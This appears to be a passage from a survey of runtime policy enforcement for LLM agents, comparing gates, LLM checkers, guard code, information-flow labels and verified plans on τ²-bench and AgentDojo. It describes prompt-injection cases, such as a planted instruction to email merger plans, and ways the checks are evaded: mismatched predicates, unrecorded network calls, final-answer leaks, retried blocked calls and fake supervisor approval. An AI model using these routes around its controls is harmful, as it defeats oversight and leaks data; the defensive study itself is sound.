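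The replay needs no language model or invented test cases, but it does need transcripts from an agent that was already working, which a company launching its first agent will not have. It can also only screen for possible errors, because a run can pass even though one of its calls broke the policy, so a refusal in a successful run is not always a mistake. Yu and colleagues flag a pairing when it refuses at least 90% of such calls, a threshold they chose with the telecoms rule in mind. Nothing in the airline or shop rules reached it, though the confirmation rule came close by refusing 5 of 6 bookings. The threshold would miss a rule that refuses a quarter of legitimate calls.

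### Fewer violations and fewer actions

Yu and colleagues ran the same agent with and without the gate, five times on each airline task and four times on each shop task. The agent used the open model gemma-4-26B. They counted violations with separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, because a gate will always look good when measured against its own rules.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
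|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls that ran | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations among them | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Rate if one "yes" can cover several actions | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Runs that passed the task | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that passed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The fourth row exists because the policy is ambiguous. The agent must "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)" before changing anything. If the agent announces three changes and the customer says yes once, the hand-written rules count the second and third as violations, whereas a more lenient reader would accept all three. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Yu and colleagues used to audit a sample of 160 calls, often applied the lenient reading. It also made plain mistakes, such as classifying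 a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window. The gate greatly reduces violations under either reading, but nearly half of the airline agent's original violations count only under the strict one.

For the airline, the gated agent made about a third as many changes as the ungated one, because the gate refused 226 attempts. An agent that hardly acts can have a very low violation rate per executed call, so violations per conversation are a better measure. They fell from 0.94 to 0.01 for the airline and from 0.41 to 0.09 for the shop, where the gate barely affected the number of changes.

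Inactivity may also explain much of the rise in task success. Since 24 of the 50 airline tasks call for a refusal, an agent that never changed anything could pass about 48% of the tasks, and the gated agent passed 47.6%. The problem is clearer with a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, whose pass rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8% with the gate. It passed 117 of 250 runs but executed only 28 changes across all of them, so at least 89 passes involved no change to the database.

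Yu and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to the agent's chance to recover when a forbidden cancellation is blocked, since one that goes through leaves the database in the wrong state and fails the task. The two explanations can both be true, and pass rates for the 26 tasks that require a change would help to separate them. The shop is a useful comparison because only 7 of its 114 tasks call for a refusal. Its pass rate fell slightly with the gate, by an amount that could easily be chance.

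τ²-bench also measures reliability with $\mathrm{pass}^k$, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at a task. If it succeeded $c$ times in $n$ attempts, the estimate for that task is

$$\mathrm{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts has a $\mathrm{pass}^k$ score of 0.8 for $k=1$, 0.6 for $k=2$ and zero for $k=5$. The airline's average $\mathrm{pass}^5$ rose from 20% to 32%, but this improvement is not statistically significant. The improvement is significant for $k=2$, $3$ and $4$, but not for $k=1$.

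Most of the remaining violations come from clauses that the compiler missed. For the shop, 21 of the 40 fall under two such clauses, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. The hand-written rules also lacked these clauses until the audit. Before Yu and colleagues added them, the gated shop's violation rate was 3.3%, less than half the figure they now report. Further gaps are likely, because the compiler extracted candidates from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop policy.

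### Legitimate work that the gate refuses

The basic economy rule was too broad. The airline's policy also lets any customer change cabin as long as the flights stay the same, and the agent uses `update_reservation_flights` for both kinds of change. The rule against changing flights therefore also blocks a passenger who wants to pay for a better seat on the same flight. In the sample of successful ungated runs that Yu and colleagues examined, the rule would have blocked 15 calls, all cabin-only changes. The policy permitted at least four of them. The auditing model flagged the other 11 for reasons that the rule does not test, such as how the agent had presented the price.

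This is a failure of validation, and the hand-written rules contain the same mistake. They flagged ten cabin-only changes by the ungated agent as violations, even though those calls broke no other encoded clause. Comparing the compiled and hand-written rules could not have exposed the error, because both encode the same misreading of the policy. A better predicate would compare the flights in the call with those already booked.

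The estimated downside is much larger on AgentDojo, a public test in which agents meet prompt injections during ordinary tasks. It records whether the attacker succeeds and whether the agent finishes the task, and it also measures performance on ordinary tasks with no attack present. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for each of its four settings. They already knew the attacks, and they concede that several clauses for Slack, travel and the office workspace name the attacks' targets.

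| AgentDojo setting | Attacks that succeed, no gate | Attacks that succeed, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

In tests on Slack, a simulated workplace messaging service, an earlier set of rules let 15 of 105 attacks run. One rule was meant to block messages and invitations to unknown recipients, but its predicate read an argument called `recipient`, which several of Slack's tools do not have. Because it was a forbidden rule, it never blocked anything on those tools. Yu and colleagues added a check that finds such rules and substitutes a broader predicate, which tests whether the user named the target, whatever kind of target it is. Executed attacks fell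 from 15 to none, but success on ordinary tasks, which the earlier rules had already reduced, fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

The rule blocks some ordinary Slack work because that work resembles the attack. For example, a user may ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to the team. The agent finds the link by reading a message, just as it would find an attacker's link, so the rule blocks both. Banking is affected less because customers usually name the person they want to pay, or have paid them before. But the rule still blocks a payment when a customer asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only on the bill. The losses in Slack and the workspace are too large to be due to chance, though the smaller losses in banking and travel could be.

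Few companies would deploy a messaging agent that completes only one in seven ordinary tasks. A company would probably loosen the rule, for example by trusting links from colleagues, and would then need to test whether attackers could exploit the exception. Yu and colleagues have not tested any such looser rule.

### What the static checks cannot establish

The structural checks confirm that the tools named in a rule exist and that the arguments a predicate reads are ones the tool accepts. They cannot establish that the predicate means the same thing as the policy sentence. Such a mismatch makes the basic economy rule block too much and a rule for AgentDojo's travel agent block too little. The travel policy allows a calendar event only if the user asked for that event, but the compiled rule checks only whether the user asked for any change at all. Because one user had asked the agent to send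 an email, the gate let an attacker's event into the calendar.

The checks also look for most defects in one rule at a time. Two rules that are each satisfiable can still block each other permanently if each guards the tool that would satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own vocabulary, and it loaded without any reported problem.

The checks cannot enforce a rule that nobody extracted, and they do not help when the policy itself is too permissive. In 8 of 288 banking attacks, the agent made the payment that the attacker had asked for, sending it to someone the customer had paid before. The policy permits payments to known payees, so the gate allowed these. The money did not reach the attacker, but the customer had not asked for the payment. An attacker might even become a known payee by first sending the customer a small sum, but AgentDojo's attacks cannot test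 this.

### A model that checks every call

PolicyGuard instead uses a language model to check each state-changing call. The model reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool being called. It then passes the call or blocks it with a message listing what is missing, such as an offer of travel insurance. Kang and colleagues divide the airline's policy into 43 requirements and find that 29 of them depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. For example, a booking call, like the refund call earlier, looks the same whether or not the customer has agreed to it.

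They also state this limit mathematically. Let $A$ be the proposed call, $H$ everything that came before it and $p(H,A)$ the probability that the call complies with the policy. A check that sees only $A$ and predicts compliance has a lowest possible mean squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(H,A)(1-p(H,A))\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p(H,A)\mid A)\big]$$

The first term remains even when a check has the full history. The second term comes from ignoring the history, and it disappears only if the history never affects the answer. The NOMOS gate reduces the second term by recording facts from earlier steps, but it records only facts for which somebody has written a predicate.

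With PolicyGuard, the share of airline tasks that agents passed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the gain came from better refusals. All three agents passed all 24 refusal tasks, but their results on the 26 tasks that require a change did not improve significantly.

The checking model also makes errors. It accepted an agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and the booking system then rejected the payment for insufficient funds. It also blocked a customer who had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", because the reply was not the single word "yes". When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the share of refusal tasks that the agent passed in all four attempts fell from 100% to 87.5%, still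 above the 75% without PolicyGuard.

Checking every call also takes time. PolicyGuard added an average of 13 seconds per task for GPT 5.4 and 45 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yu and colleagues compared their gate with their own version of PolicyGuard and found no significant difference in task success when PolicyGuard used a strong model as the checker. That version made 347 model calls over 250 conversations, while the gate made none and took about three millionths of a second per decision. With a small local model as the checker, PolicyGuard was much less reliable than the gate. Yu and colleagues were evaluating a competitor to their own gate, so their comparison deserves some suspicion, but Kang and colleagues also report worse results with a smaller checker.

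### Guard code with generated tests

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, an IBM system that keeps the language model out of most runtime decisions by having it write code beforehand. The model links passages of the policy to tools and invents examples of compliance and violation. It then turns the examples into tests, writes a guard function for each tool and rewrites the code until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. Code can express more than the fixed vocabulary of NOMOS, but the tests come from the model's own reading of the policy. If the model misreads a sentence, the code can repeat the mistake and still pass the tests.

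Independent tests give some idea of how often the code is wrong. On the researchers' 61 handwritten tests, the best guards passed 82% on average when a person had linked the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had done so. On 22 airline tasks in which the customer's request breaks the policy, the share of successful attempts rose from 45% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks that the agent passed in all ten attempts rose from 23% to 50%. These tasks come from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They are a poor test of over-blocking because none of them contains a fully permitted request.

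Kang and colleagues ran ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench and found serious over-blocking, with between 71% and 79% of attempted changes blocked. Of the 26 tasks that require a change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 13 in all four attempts without ToolGuard and only 5 with it. But the two teams disagree about whether ToolGuard can read the chat history. Zwerdling and colleagues list it among the inputs to every guard, and *PolicyGuide* (2026), a later paper on a rival system, also describes ToolGuard as able to use it. Kang and colleagues write that the guards do not receive it. If they tested a version without chat history, their results may understate what the design can do, since so many of the airline's requirements depend on the conversation.

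Like any gate, ToolGuard also misses an agent that should have cancelled a flight and never tried, as Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge.

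## An information barrier: rules that depend on earlier actions

Most of the airline's rules depend on one or two facts from earlier in the conversation, such as the cabin on a booking or a customer's "yes", but an information barrier depends on everything the agent has read. A bank that advises on takeovers holds information that would move share prices if it leaked, so it keeps its advisers apart from its traders. If the advisers use an agent, the agent must not pass deal information to the traders.

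Suppose an adviser asks the agent for a briefing on Norvik, an invented steel company that one of the bank's clients secretly plans to buy. The agent may read public documents and deal files, look up prices, write to the advisers' folder and send routine market questions to the trading desk's agent. It takes five steps:

| Step | Action | Ordinary permissions | Has the agent read a deal file? | Barrier rule |
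|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read Norvik's published accounts | Allow | No | Allow |
| 2 | Open the file on the planned takeover | Allow | Yes, from now on | Allow |
| 3 | Look up Norvik's share price | Allow | Yes | Allow |
| 4 | Save a draft briefing in the advisers' folder | Allow | Yes | Allow |
| 5 | Ask the trading agent how many Norvik shares the bank could buy in a day | Allow | Yes | Block |

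The question in step 5 quotes nothing from the deal file, and on most days it would be routine. But a trader who learns that the advisory side is asking about buying Norvik in bulk can guess the rest. The barrier rule forbids any message to trading after the agent has read a deal file:

$$\forall i:\ \mathrm{toTrading}(a_i)\rightarrow \neg\exists j<i,\ \exists d:\ \big(a_j=\mathrm{read}(d)\wedge \mathrm{deal}(d)\big)$$

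This is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it while storing only one yes-or-no value per run. If the run had not included step 2, the gate would have allowed the same question.

### A policy as a function of the trace

Kaptein and colleagues build their framework around rules of this kind. They define each policy $j$ as a function that the gate evaluates before every action:

$$\pi_j(A,P_i,s^*,\Sigma)\rightarrow[0,1]$$

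$A$ is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. $P_i$ is the trace up to step $i$, and $s^*$ is the proposed action. $\Sigma$ is the organisation's shared state, a record of facts about all its agents, such as which of them have read data from one side of a barrier. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor with the stored inputs can recompute any decision.

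For the barrier, the function returns 0 for steps 1 to 4 and 1 for step 5. Other policies return values between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, the score for an external message is the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, divided by the maximum on the sensitivity scale.

Access control is the special case in which the function looks up only the agent and the type of action:

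$$\pi_{\text{access}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the agent may take this type of action}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Ordinary permissions allow step 5 because they ignore the trace. A prompt such as "never tell trading about deals" is not a policy function, because nothing evaluates the proposed action.

The gate combines the policies into one score for the step:

$$v_i=1-\prod_j(1-\pi_j)$$

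If one policy returns 0.2 and another 0.1, the combined score is $1-0.8\times0.9=0.28$. This is the probability of at least one violation only if the policies are independent, and two policies that detect the same leak would count it twice. Depending on the score, the gate lets the action through, pauses to give the agent a hint or ask a person, or blocks the action and ends the task.

For the firm as a whole, the aim is to get as much value as possible from completed tasks while keeping the total expected violations within a risk budget $B$:

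$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{tasks}} v_T\Big]\le B$$

Here $v_T$ is a task's score at its last step. If $B$ is 0.1 and every running task scores 0.002, the firm can run 50 tasks at once. Kaptein and colleagues do not say which tasks to stop when the budget runs out. Their use of the last step also looks like a mistake, because under the example policy on external messages, an agent could send a message that scores 0.6, then save a file, which scores 0, and the task's final score would be 0. A firm would do better to carry each task's risk forward from step to step.

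The paper reports no experiments, and it describes a product made by its authors' company, Kyvvu. The product treats the scores as severity ratings because there are not yet enough labelled traces to turn them into probabilities. Until there are, a budget of 0.1 does not correspond to any number of violations. The barrier rule avoids this problem because it returns only 0 or 1, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most company policies to do the same.

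### Temporal logic: rules about order

The framework does not prescribe a language for writing the rules. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step from here on" and $\mathsf{F}$ means "at this step or a later one". In this notation the barrier is short:

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\mathrm{readDeal}\rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathrm{toTrading}\big)$$

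Before each tool call, the software adds the proposed call to the trace so far and tests whether the call would definitely break a rule. In the Norvik trace, the call at step 5 would do so. The rule $\mathsf{G}(\mathrm{search}\rightarrow\mathsf{F}\,\mathrm{cite})$, which requires a citation after every search, is a liveness property, so the software leaves it for a check after the run.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven open models on twelve task patterns that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. Each model completed 360 runs in each setting. They measured compliance as the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied. Blocking a forbidden call with a warning raised average compliance for five of the seven models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and lowered it slightly for the other two. The tests used artificial arithmetic tools, so the results may not carry over to a bank's systems.

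This setting would also fail as a barrier, because an agent can get a blocked call through by repeating it with the same arguments. A stricter setting ends the run once the agent has broken the same rule three times. Three models scored lower under it than with no enforcement, which Elkoussy and Perez attribute to runs ending before the agent could recover. Their score counts required steps as well as forbidden ones, so a stopped run loses marks for required steps it didn't reach. A bank would usually prefer an unfinished briefing to a leak. It should count barrier violations separately, because a run that leaked a deal could still score above 0.9 if the barrier were one rule among twenty.

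The same score can serve as a training signal. When Elkoussy and Perez used it as the main part of the reward for a small model, the model's compliance on the full set of tasks rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its correct answers from 13% to 57%. The gate would probably block a model trained this way less often, but the bank would still need the gate.

### A graph of what influenced what

The order of actions is only a rough guide to whether one influenced another. Suppose the bank runs two agents at once, one working on the Norvik deal and the other writing public market commentary. In a combined log, the commentary agent's message to trading may appear after the deal agent has opened the deal file. A rule based on order would then block the message even if the file had no influence on it.

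Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, which replaces the ordered log with a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a node, and an arrow runs to it from every earlier event that may have influenced it. The rules are in Datalog, a language for database queries that lets a definition refer to itself. The barrier takes three lines:

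```
DealInfluenced(e) :- ReadsDealFile(e).
DealInfluenced(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), DealInfluenced(d).
Deny(a) :- SendsToTrading(a), DealInfluenced(a).
```

An event counts as deal-influenced if it reads a deal file or depends on another deal-influenced event, however long the chain. FORGE denies any deal-influenced message to trading. In the Norvik trace, the chain runs from the contents of the deal file to the model's next output and then to the question in step 5. No such chain leads to the commentary agent's message, so FORGE allows it.

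The graph is less precise inside a single conversation. FORGE records every model output as dependent on everything in the model's input, because nobody can reliably tell which parts the model used. So for one agent with one continuous conversation, the graph blocks much the same messages as the rule about order.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a case close to the bank's. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document that contained a planted instruction to email top-secret merger plans to an outsider. When only a prompt forbade leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them under any of three sets of rules, and it still completed a legitimate email task every time. Five trials of one attack on a small model are weak evidence of how often agents try to leak. But FORGE's decision does not depend on the model, so it should also block leaks by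 stronger models.

An earlier version of FORGE was called PCAS. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a paper on a competing system, reports that PCAS raised compliance from 48% to 93%, with no violations in the runs where it was active. These figures are consistent only if "compliance" also included something like finishing the task. The later FORGE paper reports task success directly, on all the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench. Averaged over three frontier models, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. Nearly all of the airline gain comes from the 33 of 150 task-model pairs in which FORGE blocked something. As with NOMOS, some of this gain may come from tasks where the right outcome is to refuse.

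### Labels that travel with the data

A label attached to a piece of data can record who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system built on such labels. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. If advisers and lawyers may read the deal file, and advisers and traders may read a table of prices, then a note based on both has this label:

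$$\{\text{advisers},\text{lawyers}\}\cap\{\text{advisers},\text{traders}\}=\{\text{advisers}\}$$

The gate allows a message only if every recipient is listed in the label, so the note cannot go to trading. Other labels mark whether data comes from a trusted source, and FIDES can block important actions when untrusted text may have influenced them.

Since a model's output takes on the labels of everything in its input, FIDES is designed to keep restricted data out of the input. It stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. In principle, the bank's agent could forward a deal file to the lawyers without the model reading it, and would still be allowed to message trading afterwards.

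CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and the other, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts what the task needs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags at every tool call. The plans are written in a restricted form of Python, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features inherited from Python still make them hard to analyse in advance.

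Labels can cost a lot of task success. Costa and colleagues measured it on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, with no attack present and GPT-4o as the model:

| AgentDojo setting | Standard agent, no checks | Standard agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

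Part of this loss is due to the model. GPT-4o often confused the variables, and FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with it and 68% with the stronger o1. Today's models would probably do better. But a better model cannot complete tasks that the policy forbids, such as paying a bill by following instructions in an untrusted file. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable", but the results in the table vary enough that a deployer should probably measure the loss on its own tasks.

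Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks with label checks on, after reviewing a few that AgentDojo had scored as successes. The result depends on correct labels, and they based theirs on the test itself, marking a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A bank has no such list of attacks to work from, and someone there has to label every deal file before the barrier can work.

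### Actions that leave no record

Order rules, graphs and labels all fail if an action bypasses the record. FORGE intercepts tool calls in the agent frameworks it supports and requests made through two common web libraries, so a program that opens its own network connection bypasses it. Kaptein and colleagues raise the same problem for agents that can write code, since a script may count as one step in the trace while sending several messages. They suggest running such code in a sandbox that exposes each system call as a separate step, or withholding code execution from agents in high-risk work. For an agent that handles deal files, withholding code execution seems safer.

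Information can also leak by a much more ordinary route, the agent's final answer. In Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the few attacks that achieved anything despite FORGE did so through the final answer, which FORGE did not check in that set-up. The bank's agent could likewise put deal information into a reply to an employee who also works with the traders. The bank can treat every reply as a message with a recipient and apply the barrier to it. This does not stop the recipient from repeating the answer to others, so the bank still needs its existing rules for staff.

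### Paraphrases and silences

A filter that searches outgoing messages for "Norvik" or "takeover" will miss "expect news in Nordic steel". Graphs and labels catch this paraphrase because they don't depend on the wording. The model had the deal file in its input, so anything it wrote afterwards inherits the restriction, even an unrelated message about the weather.

Such rules do not fully control the information that an agent's choices reveal. Costa and colleagues prove that their checks can stop restricted data from flowing directly into a message, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Closing that gap would roughly mean forbidding every outward action after any restricted read, which they consider too strict for general use. The bank's barrier is about that strict towards trading, and it can still leak information. If the advisory agent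 asks the traders about Norvik every Monday and then misses a week, the traders can learn something from the missing question. The bank could stop routine questions about individual companies, or send them on a fixed schedule from an agent that never reads deal files.

Sometimes part of the information has to cross the barrier. Palumbo and colleagues give an example from OpenClaw, a personal agent that serves several people. A manager's agent asks whether an employee named Alex is free this week, and the reply mentions medical appointments and stress over a failed pitch. A rule calls a language model to check whether the reply gives reasons for Alex's availability, and FORGE blocks the reply because it does. The replying agent then rewrites it from the rejected text and an explanation of the problem. The agent has no access to the original records at this stage, so it can remove private details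 but not look up new ones. The version that passes the check gives only the times when Alex is free. The design is sensible, but the check again relies on a model's judgement, and Palumbo and colleagues accept that one missed phrase is a breach of privacy. They have not measured how often that happens when someone is trying to fool the check.

### Several agents and one record

The barrier can fail even when no single agent breaks it. Suppose the advisory agent reads the deal file and writes a summary to a shared folder, and a scheduling agent reads the summary and messages trading. The scheduling agent's trace has no record of the deal file. Kaptein and colleagues include the shared state $\Sigma$ for such cases. They also recommend that when one agent delegates to another, at least the sensitivity level and any barrier tags pass back to the delegating agent. FORGE's graph covers the shared-folder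 case if it records both the writing and the reading of the summary.

These rules can fail when the shared record is out of date. If the scheduling agent reads the summary and the record doesn't yet show it, the gate lets the agent's message through. Kyvvu's product updates its record with a delay, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents run at once. FORGE delays each decision until its copy of the graph includes everything that led to the proposed action. This works unless a tool starts parallel tasks internally and sends messages that FORGE does not record in time.

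Palumbo and colleagues tested rules across agents in a system where five agents review evidence on drug side effects. An agent needed approval before it could query a drug-label database, and each new session needed a new approval. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. Average running time rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE, mostly because agents queried first and asked for approval after being refused.

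A bank also needs lawful exceptions, for instance when the compliance department lets a trader know about a deal. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that applies one set of rules to tool calls and to messages between agents. A rule can give priority to an exception if the agent presents a credential from an issuer named in the policy. It can also attach a duty to the permission, such as notifying an officer by a deadline, and the software alerts someone if the deadline is missed. The prototype only simulates credential checks, which a real barrier would have to perform correctly.

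This approach does not cover agents that the bank does not control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the advisory agent consults an outside law firm's agent, and that agent later contacts the trading desk, the bank's graph has no arrow between the two events. The law firm would have to agree to keep the bank's labels attached to the data, and the bank would have little way to check that it did.

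### When the restriction spreads to everything

If an agent with a long memory reads one deal file on Monday, then by Friday everything it has written since is off limits to trading, as is the work of every agent that read its notes. People then ask for exceptions or stop using the agent. The standard agent's fall from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack shows how much a similar rule about untrusted text can reduce an agent's usefulness.

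FIDES's hidden variables help when the model doesn't need to read the data. When it does, Costa and colleagues suggest that a separate model without tools should read the data and return an answer from a short fixed list, such as yes or no. The label on the answer records how little information the answer can contain, and a policy may accept such an answer where it would reject free text. This works well against planted instructions, because an attacker can do little with a single "yes". It is much less suitable for protecting secrets, because a one-word answer to a question like "Is anyone planning to buy Norvik?" can reveal the entire secret.

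Finer rules can also recover lost work. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues compared FIDES's policy with their own, which checks whether the user asked for an action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. The agent completed 79.0% of ordinary tasks with neither policy, 32.2% with FIDES's and 57.3% with theirs. Both policies cut the rate of successful attacks from 25.2% to below 2%. The comparison probably understates FIDES's performance, because it seems to have used AgentDojo's standard agent without the hidden variables. The finer policy is also better suited to stopping planted instructions than to enforcing barriers, because an adviser may sincerely ask the agent to send the question in step 5, and sending it would still reveal the deal.

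Some researchers try to measure influence instead of assuming it. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which inputs affected a model's answer and generates the answer again from those inputs alone, so the new answer carries fewer labels. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) attaches probabilities to the basic facts in a trace and calculates the probability that a result is sensitive. This suits documents whose status is unclear, but the bank would have to choose an acceptable probability of a leak, and the probabilities would need calibration, which Kaptein and colleagues' scores lack.

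The simplest remedy is to give the agent less to remember. In the OpenClaw example, Palumbo and colleagues split one agent with a shared memory into four, each with its own files, and let them communicate only through a tool that FORGE monitors. A bank could similarly start a new agent for each deal and keep a separate one for market questions, so that the restriction applies only to the deal's agent and ends with it. The advisers would then have to repeat some background to each agent and choose the right agent before asking a question.

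## Proving that a plan follows the rules before it runs

Gates, graphs and labels check one call at a time, so an agent may carry out every other step of a plan before the last one is rejected. For example, it could cancel a customer's flight before a check rejects the replacement booking as against the rules. *Soteria*, from Princeton University and the software company Snowflake, tries to avoid this by checking the whole plan before it runs. A language model writes the plan, and a program verifier called Dafny tries to prove that every way of carrying it out follows the rules.

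A verifier checks a claim about a program for all possible inputs, whereas a test runs the program on only a few chosen ones. The verifier turns the claim into a logical formula and has a solver look for values that would make the claim false. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the claim holds for every run.

### What a tool requires and what it guarantees

Each tool in Soteria has a contract, made up of a precondition that the tool's inputs must meet and a postcondition that its result will then meet. For `Cancel-Resv`, the airline's cancellation tool, the precondition might be that the reservation number is valid, and the postcondition might be that the tool returns that reservation with the status "cancelled".

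Preconditions here concern only the inputs to a single call. Rules about what the agent must have done earlier, like the refund rule, are separate formulas over the trace. A language model drafts the contracts and formulas, and people then check them and add what is missing. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks the developers tested the system on.

### A cancellation plan with one bad branch

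*Soteria* works through a customer's request to cancel a reservation under two simplified rules. The agent must check that nobody has flown any part of the trip, and the booking must be at most 24 hours old. Suppose the model writes this plan:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | `resv = Get-Resv(rid)` | Check age |
| Check age | `hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.booked, now)` | Decide |
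| Decide | None | Cancel if `hrs ≤ 24`, otherwise Refuse |
| Cancel | `Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)` | Done |

The plan applies the 24-hour rule but never calls `No-Flown`, the tool that checks for flown flights.

Dafny has to prove three things about a plan. One is that every call meets its tool's precondition. Let $\Sigma(s)$ stand for everything that the earlier steps guarantee about the plan's variables at state $s$. For a call to tool $a$ with arguments $\vec v$, made under the condition $g$, the formula is:

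$$\Sigma(s)\wedge g\Rightarrow P_a(\vec v)$$

At the Cancel state, $\Sigma$ contains `hrs ≤ 24` and the postconditions of the two earlier calls. The plan requires a valid reservation number to start, so the call to `Cancel-Resv` passes.

Dafny must also prove that the plan cannot get stuck. Every state has to be reachable, and wherever the plan branches, at least one of the conditions $g_1,\dots,g_n$ must hold:

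$$\Sigma(s)\Rightarrow(g_1\vee\dots\vee g_n)$$

The two conditions at Decide cover every case. If the model had written `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24`, a booking exactly 24 hours old would have met neither condition, and the proof would have failed.

Finally, every possible trace must obey the policy. For this proof, Soteria keeps an imaginary log of the calls along each path, with their step numbers, arguments and results. Write $C$ for the log of cancellations and $N$ for the log of calls to `No-Flown`. The rule on flown flights becomes a condition that must hold wherever the plan ends:

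$$\forall i<|C|\ \exists j<|N|:\ N_j.\mathrm{step}<C_i.\mathrm{step}\ \wedge\ N_j.\mathrm{rid}=C_i.\mathrm{rid}\ \wedge\ N_j.\mathrm{result}=\mathrm{true}$$

In words, each cancellation needs an earlier check of the same reservation, and that check must have found no flown flights.

| Path, counting steps from 0 | Cancellations in $C$ | Checks in $N$ | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, Refuse | None | None | True, because there is no cancellation to check |
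| Original plan, Cancel | One, at step 2 | None | False for every reservation |
| Repaired plan, Cancel | One, at step 3 | One, at step 1, with the result "true" | True |

Dafny rejects the original plan, and the model receives an error that names the rule. The model can't repair the plan by only adding a call to `No-Flown`, because the condition also requires the result to be true and the tool may return false. The new plan has to branch on the result, continuing to the age check if it is true and refusing to cancel if it is false.

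A proof about complete paths can also cover some obligations that a gate cannot enforce. One rule for file work requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and Dafny can check that every path through the plan includes that step. This works because Soteria rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier state, which keeps every path finite.

### Sub-plans

Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding. Dafny verifies each sub-plan separately, and a larger plan can then call it as if it were a tool. Dafny proves that the sub-plan's precondition holds at the call and assumes its postcondition afterwards, without examining its internal steps again.

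Sub-plans made verification much easier in a test on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed within eight retries, and nearly half passed at the first attempt. Without them, 38 of 60 passed, fewer than a quarter at the first attempt. A violation of a rule that connects actions in two sub-plans could still go undetected if neither sub-plan's contract mentions the rule, which is one reason to check the whole trace during the run as well.

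### What Soteria enforces during the run

If Soteria runs out of retries before completing a proof, it normally proceeds with the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the unproved rules. A gate then checks every tool call against the tool's precondition and the policy formulas, using the trace so far. After the call, Soteria stops the run if the result doesn't match the tool's postcondition, because the proof relied on that postcondition. It can check an outstanding duty, such as reading a file back, only when the task ends.

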